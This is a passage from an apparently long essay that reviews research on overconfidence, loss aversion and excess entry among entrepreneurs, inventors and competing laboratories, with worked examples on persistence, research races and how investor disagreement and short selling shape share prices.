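Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What Competition?*, studied founders, working professionals who had considered starting a firm but had not, and participants in an entry experiment. All three groups decided mainly by judging their own competence and paid little attention to the strength of the competition. People who reason this way will crowd into contests that look easy and avoid those that look hard, because they forget that the contest is easy or hard for everyone. The experiment showed this pattern, with too many entrants when the task was easy and too few when it was hard.

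Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, looked more closely at what entrants believed. Their 160 participants, in groups of 40, took an easy quiz and a hard one, then chose which to compete on. Each contest had one prize, either $45 or $90, awarded by a lottery that gave higher-ranked entrants more tickets. The easy contest attracted 107 people. Its entrants could expect to win $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for entrants to the hard one, and 74 of the 107 would have done better to switch. Doubling the prize made almost no difference to which contest people chose.

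In a second experiment, with another 160 people, participants could also decline both contests and take a 10% chance of $15. Of these, 103 chose the easy contest, 33 chose the hard one and 24 stayed out. Half the participants had to estimate everyone's scores before choosing, but they still believed they would beat their rivals, and the crowding did not fall.

The average results for the hard quiz, which had ten questions, show how the three groups differed.

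| Choice | Actual score on hard quiz | Estimate of own score | Estimate of average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the hard contest | 2.3 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Entered the easy contest | 1.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Entered neither | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

The people who chose the hard contest thought they had scored about 0.2 points above average. They had scored about 0.4 points above the average of all 160 participants, which was 1.9. So they were right to think they were above average and, if anything, underestimated their lead. But they overestimated their own scores, thinking they had answered more than five questions correctly when they had answered just over two. The people who chose the easy contest made the opposite errors. They underestimated their own scores on the easy quiz but overestimated their lead over the average, which they thought was 0.6 points when it was 0.1.

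In Moore and Healy's account, people overrate themselves at hard tasks but overrate others more, so most feel inferior. Cain and colleagues explain that these people go elsewhere, so the entrants to a hard contest are the minority who think they are better than others.

If this carries over to a breakthrough that everyone considers hard, excess entry should be less common than in the restaurant trade, for example. Cain and colleagues found some support for this outside the laboratory. They asked 277 people at an American university how well they understood what it takes to run a business in each of 118 industries. Industries that seemed easier, such as food stores, had higher rates of new entry than ones that seemed hard, such as mining, even after allowing for perceived barriers to entry. The evidence is only suggestive, because high entry may make an industry look easy.

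Somebody always won the prize in the quiz contests, however badly everyone did. A participant who expected five correct answers and got two lost nothing by her mistake, because only her rank mattered. In a race for a breakthrough that may be impossible, even the ablest racer could get nothing. Racers therefore need to judge the task correctly as well as their rivals, and participants in the hard contest made their largest errors about the task. The experiments suggest that such a race would attract people who correctly believe they are unusually able but overestimate how far their ability will take them.

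### Error without bias

Entrants can also be too optimistic when people in general are not. Suppose 900 inventors are each considering a different project. A third of the projects have a 15% chance of success, a third 25% and a third 35%. Each inventor estimates her own project's chance. Within each group, a third of the estimates are ten percentage points too low, a third are correct and a third are ten points too high. Entering costs 35 and success pays 100, so an inventor enters if her estimate is at least 35%.

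| True chance | Estimate if too low | Estimate if correct | Estimate if too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| 25% | 15% | 25% | 35%, enters |
| 35% | 25% | 35%, enters | 45%, enters |

Each cell holds 100 inventors, so 300 enter. Their average estimate is 38.3%, but their average chance of success is 31.7%. About 95 succeed and 205 fail, and the average entrant loses 3.3. The inventors who stay out are too pessimistic, with an average estimate of 18.3% and an average chance of 21.7%. Across all 900 inventors, the average estimate and the average chance are both 25%.

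Now suppose each estimate in the table falls by five points. Only the 100 inventors who had estimated 45% still enter. They now estimate 40%, but their true chance of success is 35%, so 65 of them will fail. They are too optimistic even though the population as a whole is too pessimistic.

Hogarth and Karelaia obtained similar results from simulations in which candidates have imperfect estimates of their own skill. In the market where 31% of candidates were skilled enough to succeed, and the correlation between estimated and actual skill was 0.5, 35% of entrants failed. They then made candidates underestimate their skill by 0.9 standard deviations on average. Only 1.7% entered, but these entrants still overestimated their skill by 0.3 standard deviations, and a fifth of them failed. Of the people who stayed out, 30% would have succeeded, but observers can't see these missed successes as they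 can see the failures.

Hogarth and Karelaia use "excess entry" for any entry that ends in failure. This is weaker than the usual meaning, that the average entrant loses money. In their model, candidates enter only if the expected payoff is positive after allowing for the unreliability of their estimates. If the population is unbiased, entrants therefore make money on average. Most entrants can still fail even if everyone decided well, because the gains of those who succeed can outweigh the losses of those who fail.

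The 900 inventors lose on average because they make no such allowance. An estimate of 35% could come from a 35% project judged correctly or a 25% project judged too favorably. The two are equally common, so an inventor with that estimate should think her chance is 30% and stay out. An estimate of 45% can only come from a 35% project. If all the inventors reasoned like this, only the 100 with estimates of 45% would enter, and they would correctly expect to break even. Noise in people's estimates therefore causes losses only if entrants also take their own estimates at face value.

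In Van den Steen's model of agents with differing priors, people take their own estimates at face value because each regards his own prior as correct and other people's as mistaken. They expect to outperform others and overestimate how precise their estimates are, so an outsider who surveyed them would find most of the usual signs of overconfidence. Van den Steen calls his agents rational, but under Hanson's argument about where priors come from, they would have to ask whether their own prior just happened to be optimistic.

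Selection on noise should be especially strong in a race for a single breakthrough, because everyone is judging the same chance of success. The 900 inventors had different projects, so a high estimate was partly a sign of a good project. If people assessing the same goal have the same information and the evidence supports 25%, someone who estimates 35% is ten points too high, and if entry requires an estimate of 35%, every entrant is too hopeful. Hogarth and Karelaia found a similar effect in simulations. In a market where only the top 16% can succeed, entrants overestimate their skill by 0.2 standard deviations when estimates are very reliable (a correlation of 0.9) and by 1.3 when the correlation is 0.5. They expect entrepreneurs to look most overconfident just after a change in technology, when people know least about how useful their skills will be.

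Recent evidence on business plans suggests that entrants are sometimes too pessimistic. *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation*, a US Census Bureau working paper by Dinlersoz and Ma (2026), compared what business applicants expected with what happened. Applicants who expected to start a business and did so typically underestimated how many people they would employ. Some underestimation is to be expected in this group, because it includes only people whose plans went well enough for them to open. A model with differing priors, learning and selection before entry fits the data without assuming a bias that all applicants share.

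### Fear of losses and love of rare wins

The older research that Hogarth and Karelaia review found that entrepreneurs and the general population differ little in their attitudes to risk, contrary to the common opinion that entrepreneurs like it. One study found entrepreneurs more cautious than other people. But Hogarth and Karelaia point out that these studies did not include entrepreneurs who had already failed and quit.

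*Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Martin Koudstaal, Randolph Sloof and Mirjam van Praag, 2016) compared entrepreneurs with managers and employees in an experiment with 2,288 people. The entrepreneurs described themselves as less averse to risk than the others did. But when they made choices with real money at stake, they were about as averse as the others to risk and to gambles with unknown odds. They differed only in being less loss averse. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Someone who counts losses double will refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, because the $100 loss weighs as much as a $200 gain.

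Loss aversion can strongly affect who enters a race. The 25% cutoff in the first section's example applies to candidates who weigh losses and gains equally. A candidate who counts losses double would need to believe there is about a 47% chance that the breakthrough is possible. If all ten candidates in that example counted losses double, only the most hopeful would enter.

Koudstaal and colleagues can't show whether people who mind losses less are drawn to business or whether years of running a business teach people to mind them less. The measures also concern the participants' own money, and a person who accepts losing it may feel differently about exposing other people to danger.

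People may also enter because rare, very large wins attract them. Thomas Åstebro studied 1,091 inventions by independent inventors in *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003). Only 75 reached the market. Of those, 60% lost money, and six earned returns above 1,400%. An investor who had backed all 1,091 would have earned about 11.4% a year, more than from a safe investment but less than the long-run return on risky shares or early-stage venture capital. Most inventors would have done better to keep their money, and the few big successes provided nearly all the return.

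Åstebro asks in his subtitle whether such figures reflect unrealistic optimism, a taste for risk or a taste for lopsided gambles, in which a small chance of a fortune makes up for a probable loss. We can't tell from returns alone, because people who misjudge the odds and people who like long shots can make the same choice.

Laferrière and colleagues removed the uncertainty about skill and odds. In their experiment, 14 players each chose between a sure 45 points and entering a market. The total payout grew more slowly than the number of entrants, so the average payout per entrant fell as more players entered. The entrants split the payout equally in one version of the game, while one entrant picked at random took all of it in the other. For any given number of entrants, average pay was the same in both versions, so someone who disliked risk should have preferred the equal split. But an average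 of 6.08 players entered when the winner took everything, compared with 4.39 when they shared. Both numbers are above the theoretical prediction of at most 3.8 for players who care only about average pay. With six entrants in the winner-take-all version, each gave up a sure 45 points for a gamble worth 33.3 on average.

Skill played no part in this game, so the players could not have been overconfident about theirs. Laferrière and colleagues also tested whether players misjudged how many others would enter, thought they could influence the random draw, or enjoyed beating people. None of these explained the excess entry, which persisted when the researchers removed the competition and kept the payoffs. They attribute it to people giving small probabilities too much weight in their decisions. With six entrants, a player has a one in six chance of winning 200. If she treats it as one in four,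 the gamble is worth 50 to her and she enters. Players whose choices in separate gambles showed this overweighting accounted for most of the excess entry.

A player who gives small chances too much weight can state the odds correctly and still act as if they were better. This makes the weighting hard to classify as either a belief or a taste, and asking her for her probability of winning would not reveal it. It could matter a great deal in a race for a breakthrough, where each racer's chance is small and the first to succeed may take most of the prize.

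### Betting on what one knows

People may also enter because they like to bet on their own abilities. In 1991 Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found that people who considered themselves football experts preferred betting on matches to betting on a random device, even though they did not know the exact odds of the matches. Non-experts preferred the random device. In *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence* (2004), Grieco and Hogarth asked whether this preference, rather than overconfidence, could explain why people enter markets.

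The participants, students in Barcelona, took either an easy or a hard version of a 20-question test. They then made six choices between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. For those who had taken the test, the unknown chance was their percentile among the other test-takers, so someone who outscored 70% of them had a 70% chance of winning. They chose the unknown gamble 47% of the time. A control group, for whom the unknown chance had nothing to do with skill, chose it 33% of the time.

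Overestimating their scores made little difference to how often students bet on themselves. Students who took the hard test overestimated their scores by 2.4 questions on average, and those who took the easy one underestimated theirs by 1.8, but both groups bet on themselves about equally often. After they learned their scores, the hard-test group bet on themselves much less and the easy-test group more. Yet a low score on a hard test is weak evidence of a low rank, because the other students found the test hard too.

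Grieco and Hogarth conclude that people seek out uncertainty in areas where they feel competent, and that overconfidence plays no part. The evidence for the first claim is better than for the second. When they asked the students to estimate their position in the group, the answers implied an average winning chance of 58%. Someone who believes she has that chance should prefer her own gamble to a 50% one even if she has no special liking for uncertainty. The true average was also 58%, because many low scorers had dropped out. Grieco and Hogarth therefore removed the eight highest scorers, which brought the true average down to 50%, and the difference from the control group remained. But this adjusts the students' actual odds, not their beliefs about them. The measure of overconfidence also fits the gamble poorly, because it compares estimated and actual scores, while the gamble depended on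 rank. Cain and colleagues found that beliefs about rank, not scores, predicted which contest people entered.

### Asking the people who stay out

Entrants may be overconfident because people in general are, or because those who happen to overestimate themselves are more likely to enter. To tell which, researchers need to know what non-entrants believe, so a survey of founders alone is not enough, however large. If errors are as often low as high, non-entrants should be slightly too pessimistic, whereas a general upward bias may make them too optimistic as well. In one of Hogarth and Karelaia's simulated markets, non-entrants underestimate their skill by 0.1 standard deviations when the population is unbiased and overestimate it by 0.3 when the population overestimates by 0.5.

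Cain and colleagues did ask non-entrants how they thought they had done. The 24 people who declined both contests thought they had scored 3.4 on average on the hard quiz, but they had scored 1.2, so selection into the contest did not create the overestimation. Entrants to the hard contest overestimated their scores by more, three points compared with about two, as expected if people whose guesses happened to be too high were more likely to enter. Non-entrants were too pessimistic about how they compared with others, placing themselves 1.2 points below average when they were about 0.7 below. A general tendency to feel superior therefore can't explain entry into the hard contest.

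Researchers can test how much people like gambling by running rounds in which chance alone decides the ranks, and can measure loss aversion directly with choices that involve real money. Someone who enters for the thrill should also admit that the odds are bad. Researchers could estimate how much each explanation contributes if they recorded estimated chances of success, risk attitudes and outcomes for the same people, including those who never enter. None of these studies does all of that for people who are considering a real venture.

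A further difficulty is that a race for one breakthrough has only one outcome, whereas business researchers can compare the predictions of thousands of founders with thousands of outcomes. If thirty racers each give a goal a 40% chance and it turns out to be impossible, their estimate may still have been right given the evidence they had. A single success or failure is weak evidence about whether their confidence was justified, so researchers would also have to check how well the same people predicted many smaller steps along the way.

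## Do optimists persist too long, and who gains or loses when they do?

People who enter a contest with too much hope may also stay in it too long. To show that someone has stayed too long, researchers need an opinion of the project from somebody other than its owner. Inventors pay the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, to have an analyst assess an invention before it reaches the market and advise them whether to go on. *Innovation Exit* (Åstebro and Simons, 2003) lists a new milk container, a toilet tissue holder and a meat tenderness tester among the successful inventions the centre reviewed.

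### Inventors who were told to stop

Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, found that 29% of inventors kept spending money on their projects after the centre advised them to give up, and 51% kept spending time on them. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Past spending also mattered, and inventors who had already spent $10,000 tended to spend another $10,000.

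*Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014), a review of research on why people start businesses, describes a comparison of 820 inventors with 300 other Canadians. Researchers measured overconfidence by comparing how well people thought they had done on a general knowledge test with how well they did, and optimism as a general expectation that good things will happen. The inventors scored higher on both. More optimistic inventors spent more after being advised to stop, but overconfidence was not linked to higher spending. Follow-up data showed that the extra effort had produced little or nothing of value.

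This is fairly strong evidence that optimists persist too long, because the advice came from outside, the inventors had paid for it, and it turned out to be right. A measure of general optimism predicted who would carry on, so a taste for long shots is not a good explanation. The figure for time is harder to interpret than the one for money, since some inventors probably enjoy working on their inventions whether or not the inventions sell.

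Selection could produce the link between past and future spending, which looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue because of money they can no longer recover. In Åstebro and Simons's model, an inventor pays for development only if she expects enough sales to cover it. Their example has two otherwise identical inventors, one who expects to sell four units a year and one who expects to sell six. Both must sell more than two to stay in production. Once real demand becomes known, the first has a 14.3% chance of having to quit and the second a 0.4% chance. If development costs rise enough to deter the first inventor, only the second goes ahead. Projects that cost more would then last longer, even though past spending had not influenced anyone's decision to continue.

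Inventors who reach the market respond to ordinary incentives. Åstebro and Simons found that they were less likely to withdraw a product with a high expected price and more likely to withdraw one they expected others to imitate. They were also more likely to withdraw if development had been very uncertain. This last result makes sense if some inventors had gone ahead with uncertain projects because they liked the risk or were too hopeful. If inventors were unbiased and indifferent to risk, uncertainty during development should not affect withdrawal, because the development cost is already spent by the time a product is on sale.

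### Good reasons to stay

Lowe and Ziedonis (2006), in *Overoptimism and the performance of entrepreneurial firms*, studied efforts to commercialise inventions from the University of California. They found that startups continued unsuccessful development for longer than established firms did, which they note could reflect either over-optimism or rational decision making. Over-optimism did not appear to determine who founded a company.

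One rational explanation for a startup persisting longer than an established firm is that the established firm has other work for its staff. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance that an invention can be made to work. As in the first section's example, a year of work costs 3, the prize is 40 and a workable project has a 30% chance of success each year. The startup should continue until its belief falls below 25%, which takes five failed years. If the established firm could earn an extra 3 a year by moving the same people to another project, its real cost is 6 and its cutoff is 50%. It should then leave after two failed years, even though it started with the same belief as the startup.

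Entrepreneurs may also know more than observers realise. *The Impact of Learning and Overconfidence on Entrepreneurial Entry and Exit* (Chen, Croson and colleagues, 2018) uses a computer model of founders who learn about their prospects both before and after they enter. According to an article from the Wisconsin School of Business, Posen, one of the researchers, has in mind a founder who gets an idea while working at another job, spends several months or a year finding out whether it is sound, and only then decides whether to invest.

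Suppose two founders begin with a belief of 50%. One enters at once and, like the most hopeful candidate in the first section, quits after four failed years. The other first runs two tests, each of which is right 70% of the time. Both results are good, so she enters with a belief of 84%. She then updates on each failure exactly as the first founder does, but doesn't quit until the eighth. An observer who didn't know about her tests would think she had ignored four years of bad news.

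In simulations by Chen and colleagues, fully rational founders could look overconfident and slow to leave. Those who had paid more to enter also stayed longer, which resembles the sunk-cost fallacy. When the researchers gave founders biases, those whose biases most harmed their later performance were the most likely to enter. As some founders left, the mix of biases among those who remained changed. These results come from a model, so they show that rational learning could explain slow exits, but not how often it does.

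Some people keep running a business long after they have had time to learn that it pays badly. Åstebro and colleagues compared Danish employees and self-employed people who had held the same position for at least ten years. Many of the self-employed earned less than a typical employee. In American data that their review cites, people who had been in business for ten years earned about 35% less than they could have earned as employees.

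Entrepreneurs who persist for a long time aren't necessarily mistaken about their prospects. They may like being their own boss. In one experiment, 108 students could tie their pay either to their own answer to a question or to a partner's. They gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to depend on themselves. An entrepreneur with the same preference could know exactly how poor her prospects are and still want to stay. But the inventors who ignored the centre's advice do seem to have been too optimistic, since optimism predicted how much they spent.

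### A population in which everyone feels special

Even mistaken persistence may produce something useful. Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*, model a large population of equally able and equally overconfident entrepreneurs. Each develops a project whose value moves at random, with no tendency to rise, but believes that her own project does tend to rise. She knows that the others believe the same about theirs and thinks they are deluded.

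An entrepreneur pays a steady cost while she searches. She can stop at any time and use the best version she has found so far. She cares about how good that version is and how it ranks against other people's.

Because she can always go back to her best version, a bad patch is not in itself a reason to stop. What matters is how far the project has fallen below its best, since it has to make up all that ground before it can improve on it. She quits when the gap reaches a limit. For someone who doesn't care about rank, the limit is

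d = (σ² / 2μ) × ln(c / (c − μ)).

Here c is the cost of searching for a year, μ is the yearly improvement she wrongly expects, and σ² is the variance of the yearly change in the project's value. The correct belief is that μ is zero, and as μ approaches zero, the limit approaches σ² / 2c. As μ approaches c, the limit grows without bound. Someone who expects her project to gain at least as much each year as the search costs would never stop.

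A larger limit also leads to better discoveries on average. Suppose the limit is 10 points. Whatever her best discovery so far, there is about a 10% chance that she will hit the limit and quit before she improves on it by another point. With a limit of 20 points, that chance is about 5%. Her final discovery is therefore worth 10 points on average with the smaller limit and 20 with the larger one. Search time rises with the square of the limit, so an entrepreneur who doubles her limit finds something twice as good on average but takes four times as long.

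The table shows the results of these formulas for people who don't care about rank. Searching costs 5 points a year, and the standard deviation of the yearly change in a project's value is 10 points. The last column shows the case where each discovery is worth twice as much to society, including its finder, as to the finder alone.

| Yearly improvement she expects | Setback limit and average discovery | Average years of search | Average cost | Average net gain to her | Average net gain to society |
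|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 10.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 2.5 | 13.9 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 4.0 | 20.2 | −0.1 | 20.0 |
| 4.5 | 25.6 | 6.5 | 32.7 | −7.1 | 18.4 |

Howes and colleagues' first main result is that a more optimistic population makes better discoveries at every rank. Its median discovery, top tenth and bottom tenth are all better than those of a less optimistic population. This is because its members abandon projects later, not because their projects are better.

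Their other main result is that discoveries become more unequal, because persistence raises the value of the best ones most. In the table, the median discovery is worth 6.9 points among entrepreneurs with correct beliefs and 13.9 among those who expect an improvement of 4 points a year. The threshold for the top tenth rises by more points, from 23 to 46.3.

Howes and colleagues conclude that such delusions are productive, but they measure output before subtracting the cost of the search. Once that cost is subtracted, every optimist in the table does worse on average than someone with correct beliefs. Caring about rank doesn't change this. It makes people search even longer, but one person can rise only if another falls, so the average reward from rank stays the same. The paper's formulas imply that the more optimistic the entrepreneurs are, the worse off they are on average, even by their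 own standards.

Optimists' persistence can produce a net gain only through its benefits to other people. If each discovery is worth twice as much to society as to its finder, the best setback limit for society is 20 points. Someone with correct beliefs stops at 10 because she ignores the benefit to others. Someone who expects an improvement of 4 points a year stops at almost exactly 20. Her mistake about her own project offsets her disregard for the benefit to others, though she earns nothing from it on average. If she were a little more optimistic, society's net gain would begin to fall.

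Doubling is a plausible assumption. Moscarini and Squintani cite a 1977 estimate by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues that the social return on innovations may be twice the private return. But the right amount of optimism depends on this ratio, and people don't base their optimism on it.

### Self-belief and risk appetite across countries

Howes and colleagues also compared countries and found that those with more entrepreneurship had more unequal incomes. Across 46 countries, the standardised coefficient between entrepreneurship and the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, was 0.60. This means that a country one standard deviation higher on one measure was typically 0.60 standard deviations higher on the other. After allowing for population and income per person, the coefficient was 0.47 across 34 countries.

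The share of people who said they had the ability to start a business was the best predictor of entrepreneurship across 50 countries, with a coefficient of 0.56. Knowing someone who had recently started a business, seeing entrepreneurship as a good career and believing that others consider you innovative also predicted it. But these had almost no effect once the researchers controlled for people's belief in their own ability. The coefficient for that belief barely changed.

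| Measure | Coefficient | Standard error | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in own ability | 0.56 | 0.12 | 50 |
| Willingness to take risks | 0.06 | 0.17 | 33 |
| Fear of failure | 0.03 | 0.14 | 50 |
| Share of household assets in equities | 0.29 | 0.23 | 26 |
| Lottery sales per person | −0.37 | 0.20 | 34 |

The four measures of risk appetite predicted entrepreneurship poorly, and countries that bought more lottery tickets had, if anything, fewer entrepreneurs. This fits the idea that entrepreneurs believe in themselves more than they like risk. But some of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. For example, the coefficient for equities is half the one for self-belief, and its margin of error includes both zero and values well above 0.56.

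The data are only correlational. People who have started a business have good reason to say they are able to, so entrepreneurship may cause self-belief. The model also requires that belief to be false, and the survey question doesn't show whether it is. Greater optimism doesn't always mean greater error. In Swedish survey data cited by Åstebro and colleagues, entrepreneurs were more optimistic about the national economy than other people, and their forecasts were more accurate.

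Comparing countries can also miss differences between people within them. The same review describes a study of Norwegian tax records in which Hans Hvide and Georgios Panos found that people who owned shares, or put more of their wealth into them, were more likely to start firms. Their firms did worse, as one would expect if people who tolerate risk are willing to start less promising businesses.

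The regressions on inequality don't quite test the model either, because the model predicts a greater absolute spread in what people discover. The Gini coefficient measures relative inequality, which doesn't change if everyone's income doubles. Among people who don't care about rank, optimism raises all discoveries by the same proportion, so the Gini coefficient of their discoveries is the same in every row of the earlier table.

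### Where the model may not apply

A British study reviewed by Åstebro and colleagues seems to contradict the model. Christopher Dawson and colleagues followed people from 1991 to 2008 and measured their optimism by how far their forecasts of their earnings as employees exceeded what they later earned. Once self-employed, the optimists earned less than the pessimists. The difference was greatest among the highest earners, whom Howes and colleagues would expect optimism to help most.

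Two explanations could reconcile these findings. First, earnings are net of costs, and the model also implies that optimists do worse once costs are counted. Second, optimists may have entered with weaker businesses, as selection would predict. Howes and colleagues exclude this second possibility by holding entry fixed, so that optimism changes only how long people search. If optimism also affects who enters, poor projects from people who should never have started might offset the better discoveries of those who persist.

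One kind of overconfidence can shorten a search, because people who are certain they already know the best option have little reason to look for another. Holger Herz, Daniel Schunk and Christian Zehnder had students and managers run a virtual ice cream stand, where they could either adjust an existing strategy or try a new one. Those who were too sure of their estimates experimented less and earned less.

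The model also makes persistence look more rewarding than it would be in a race for a single breakthrough, because its entrepreneurs always keep their best version so far. A laboratory pursuing something impossible may have nothing to sell, even if it seemed to come close.

In the first section's example, a candidate who starts out 50% sure that the goal is feasible quits after four failed years, while one who starts out 90% sure quits after ten. If the goal is feasible, the more confident candidate has a 97% chance of reaching it, compared with 76% for the other. The six possible extra years are then worth about 6.4 on average after costs, because she will probably succeed before using them all. If the goal is impossible, she uses all six and loses 18. The extra persistence is therefore worthwhile on average only if the initial chance that the goal was feasible was at least 74%. A candidate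 who starts out 90% sure gains from it if the evidence supports that confidence, but loses if the evidence supports only 50%.

### What overconfident people reveal to others

Persistence can also help others by giving them information. Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch argued in 2001 that a group may benefit from overconfident members because they reveal what they know, while more modest people follow the crowd, so their knowledge stays hidden.

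Suppose laboratories decide one after another whether to try a new method. Each starts out thinking the method has a 50% chance of success, runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier laboratories decided but not their results. A laboratory tries the method if it then thinks the chance of success is at least 50%. The first two get bad results and decline. The third gets a good result, but it can infer the two bad ones, which leaves the chance of success at only 30%, so it declines too. It would also have declined after a bad result, so later laboratories learn nothing about its result from its decision. Every later laboratory is therefore in the same position as the third, and the method would remain untried even if fifty of them got good results.

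Now suppose the head of the third laboratory thinks her tests are right 95% of the time. After her good result, she puts the chance of success at 78% and goes ahead. The others know she is overconfident but would have declined after a bad result, so they infer that her result was good and raise their own estimate from 16% to 30%. The next laboratory with a good result will put the chance at 50% and try the method too. Because of her overconfidence, later laboratories' decisions depend on their private results again.

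She bears the loss herself, because she is spending as if the method had a 78% chance of working when it has a 30% chance. The group would not benefit if everyone were extremely overconfident. If every laboratory trusted its own test completely, each would ignore what the others had done and be right only 70% of the time, however many had gone before. Nor would the group benefit if she were so stubborn that she would have gone ahead even after a bad result, because the other laboratories could then learn nothing about her test from her decision.

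If she tries the method and publishes the result, the others gain more than they do from only seeing her go ahead. A successful attempt shows them all that the method works.

### When pessimists leave too soon

The laboratories in that example give up because they can't see one another's results. Moscarini and Squintani find a similar problem in their model of two firms with private information. This problem can leave society with too little research even though the firms make no mistakes.

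They compare the race with what the firms would do as a single team sharing information. The team would run both laboratories at once and stop them together when the expected benefit no longer covered the joint cost. In the race, a firm with a poor signal leaves early because it can't see that its rival's signal was good. The rival has no reason to reveal it, since good news would encourage its competitor. The rival then carries on alone for longer than the team would have.

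Much of the missing research is therefore only delayed. Suppose each firm has a 30% chance of success in any year. Two firms working at the same time take about two years on average to produce a success, and one working alone takes more than three. This delay matters more when society is impatient for the result. When the two firms' signals are close together, the survivor's curse has the opposite effect, and both firms stay too long. Moscarini and Squintani show that if society is impatient enough, the delays outweigh the excess research, and research spending is too low on average.

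In this setting, a pessimistic firm would benefit society if it were somewhat overconfident and stayed in the race. Sharing what both firms know would solve the problem more directly, because the pessimistic firm would then stay for good reasons and also know when to stop. But the winner takes the whole prize, so neither firm wants to share.

### Duplicated effort and other uses of talent

Moscarini and Squintani point out that most models of research races instead predict too much research when innovators receive the full social value of their inventions and hide nothing from one another. Each firm tries to win the prize first and ignores what its rivals lose if it succeeds.

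The six racers from the first section illustrate this. Suppose the goal is certainly feasible, the race lasts one year, and each racer has a 30% chance of success. With five racers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. A sixth raises it to 88%. With a prize of 40, the extra five percentage points are worth 2, but the sixth racer costs 3, so the group would be better off without her. She still joins because she can expect to win 14.7% of the prize, or about 5.9, most of which would otherwise have gone to the other racers.

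The sixth racer in this example judges her chances correctly, so the waste occurs even without optimism. Optimism adds to it by bringing in people who would otherwise have stayed out, and by keeping them in the race. The entrepreneurs in Howes and colleagues' paper avoid this problem because each searches separately and one's discovery doesn't make another's useless.

The conclusion can change if others benefit from the breakthrough. If it is worth 80 to society while the winner receives 40, the sixth racer's contribution is worth 4, which justifies her cost. A seventh racer's contribution would be worth only 2.8, which would not. The conclusion also depends on how much the racers' methods differ. If all six try the same experiment, the last five may add almost nothing, but if they take different approaches, each could reach a result that the others would miss.

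Society also loses the work that racers would otherwise have done. A founder counts her lost salary, but that work may have been worth more to others than it would have paid her. In the earlier table, optimism helped society because each discovery was worth twice as much to everyone as to its finder. If society also loses twice as much as the searcher from each year of search, the two effects cancel out. The best setback limit for society is then 10 points again, which is the limit a person with correct beliefs would choose. Society may be able to tolerate a good deal of excess optimism in a race that draws people from routine work, but perhaps not in one that draws the best researchers away from other important problems.

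### Conditions under which optimism helps

In the examples where optimism helped, the optimist bore the losses from her own mistakes. A person who spends her own money has a reason to stop eventually, and if she doesn't, the money runs out. If other people bear part of the loss, she may continue after a correct estimate of the odds would have given everyone involved reason to stop. Howes and colleagues don't count harm to outsiders, so their argument for delusion doesn't apply to projects that could hurt people who never agreed to take part.

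The benefits must also reach people other than the finder. If she captured the full value of her discovery, no one else's gain would offset her losses, and society would do best if her beliefs were accurate. Publication spreads the benefits, and so does imitation, which is one reason innovators seldom receive the full value of their inventions. Acquisitions can spread them too. Lowe and Ziedonis found that many of the university technologies they studied began to make money only after an established firm bought the startup that developed them. If a startup persists longer than a large firm would, it may keep an invention in development until someone else can use it.

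Finally, people must be able to fail and try again. Suppose someone tries one new idea a year, each with a 10% chance of success. Over ten years she has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, but if her first failure ruins her, her chance is only 10%. Founders need to be able to survive failure because most new businesses fail. Of the 510,654 American businesses founded in 1996, more than half had failed by 2002, while 175 had annual sales of over $100 million, according to figures in the review by Åstebro and colleagues. An economy can absorb that many failures for the sake of those few successes as long as each failure is small and separate from the rest.

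## How do investors' beliefs decide which projects are funded?

In the ten-candidate example, someone with savings of 6 and no backer had to stop after two years, whatever they believed. With a backer they could go on, but then the backer's belief matters as well as theirs. A project can raise enough money from the few investors who rate it most highly, even if all the others turn it down.

### Ten investors and three shares

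The economist Edward Miller explained how investors' beliefs affect share prices in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977). Suppose ten investors value a share at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, an average of 55. Only three shares exist, each investor can hold one, and nobody can bet against the company. At a price of 75, the investors at 80, 90 and 100 buy all three shares. Above 80, at most two investors would buy, and below 70, at least four would want to, so the price settles between 70 and 80. It would stay there even if the six investors at 60 and below decided that the company was worthless.

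*Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (2009) summarises Miller as arguing that the price reflects only the most optimistic minority, as long as that minority can buy the whole supply. The price is therefore higher when fewer shares are on offer or when the optimists can afford more of them. With six shares instead of three, the price would settle between 40 and 50, below the average valuation. With three shares, if the investor who valued a share at 100 could afford all of them, it would settle between 90 and 100.

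Short selling lets sceptics influence the price. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and later buys one back to return, profiting if the price falls. Suppose each of the ten investors can either own one share or short one. The price drops to 40. At that price, six investors want to own a share. They hold the three original shares and three more borrowed and sold by the investors who value a share at 10, 20 and 30. The investor who values a share at 40 is indifferent. If only two sceptics could find shares to borrow, the price would settle between 50 and 60.

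The effect of disagreement also depends on short selling. The second column below is for investors who have the same average valuation but disagree half as much.

| | Valuations from 10 to 100 | Valuations from 32.5 to 77.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average valuation | 55 | 55 |
| Price without short selling | 70 to 80 | 62.5 to 67.5 |
| Price with short selling | 40 | 47.5 |

Wider disagreement among investors raises a stock's price when nobody can short it and lowers the price when everybody can. The finance scholar Doukas calls the second prediction the "divergence of opinion discount" hypothesis and notes that it assumes unrestricted short selling. Most real markets lie between the two cases. Earlier studies had tested Miller's two conditions, wide disagreement and limits on short selling, one at a time. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* tested them together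 and found significant overvaluation in stocks that met both.

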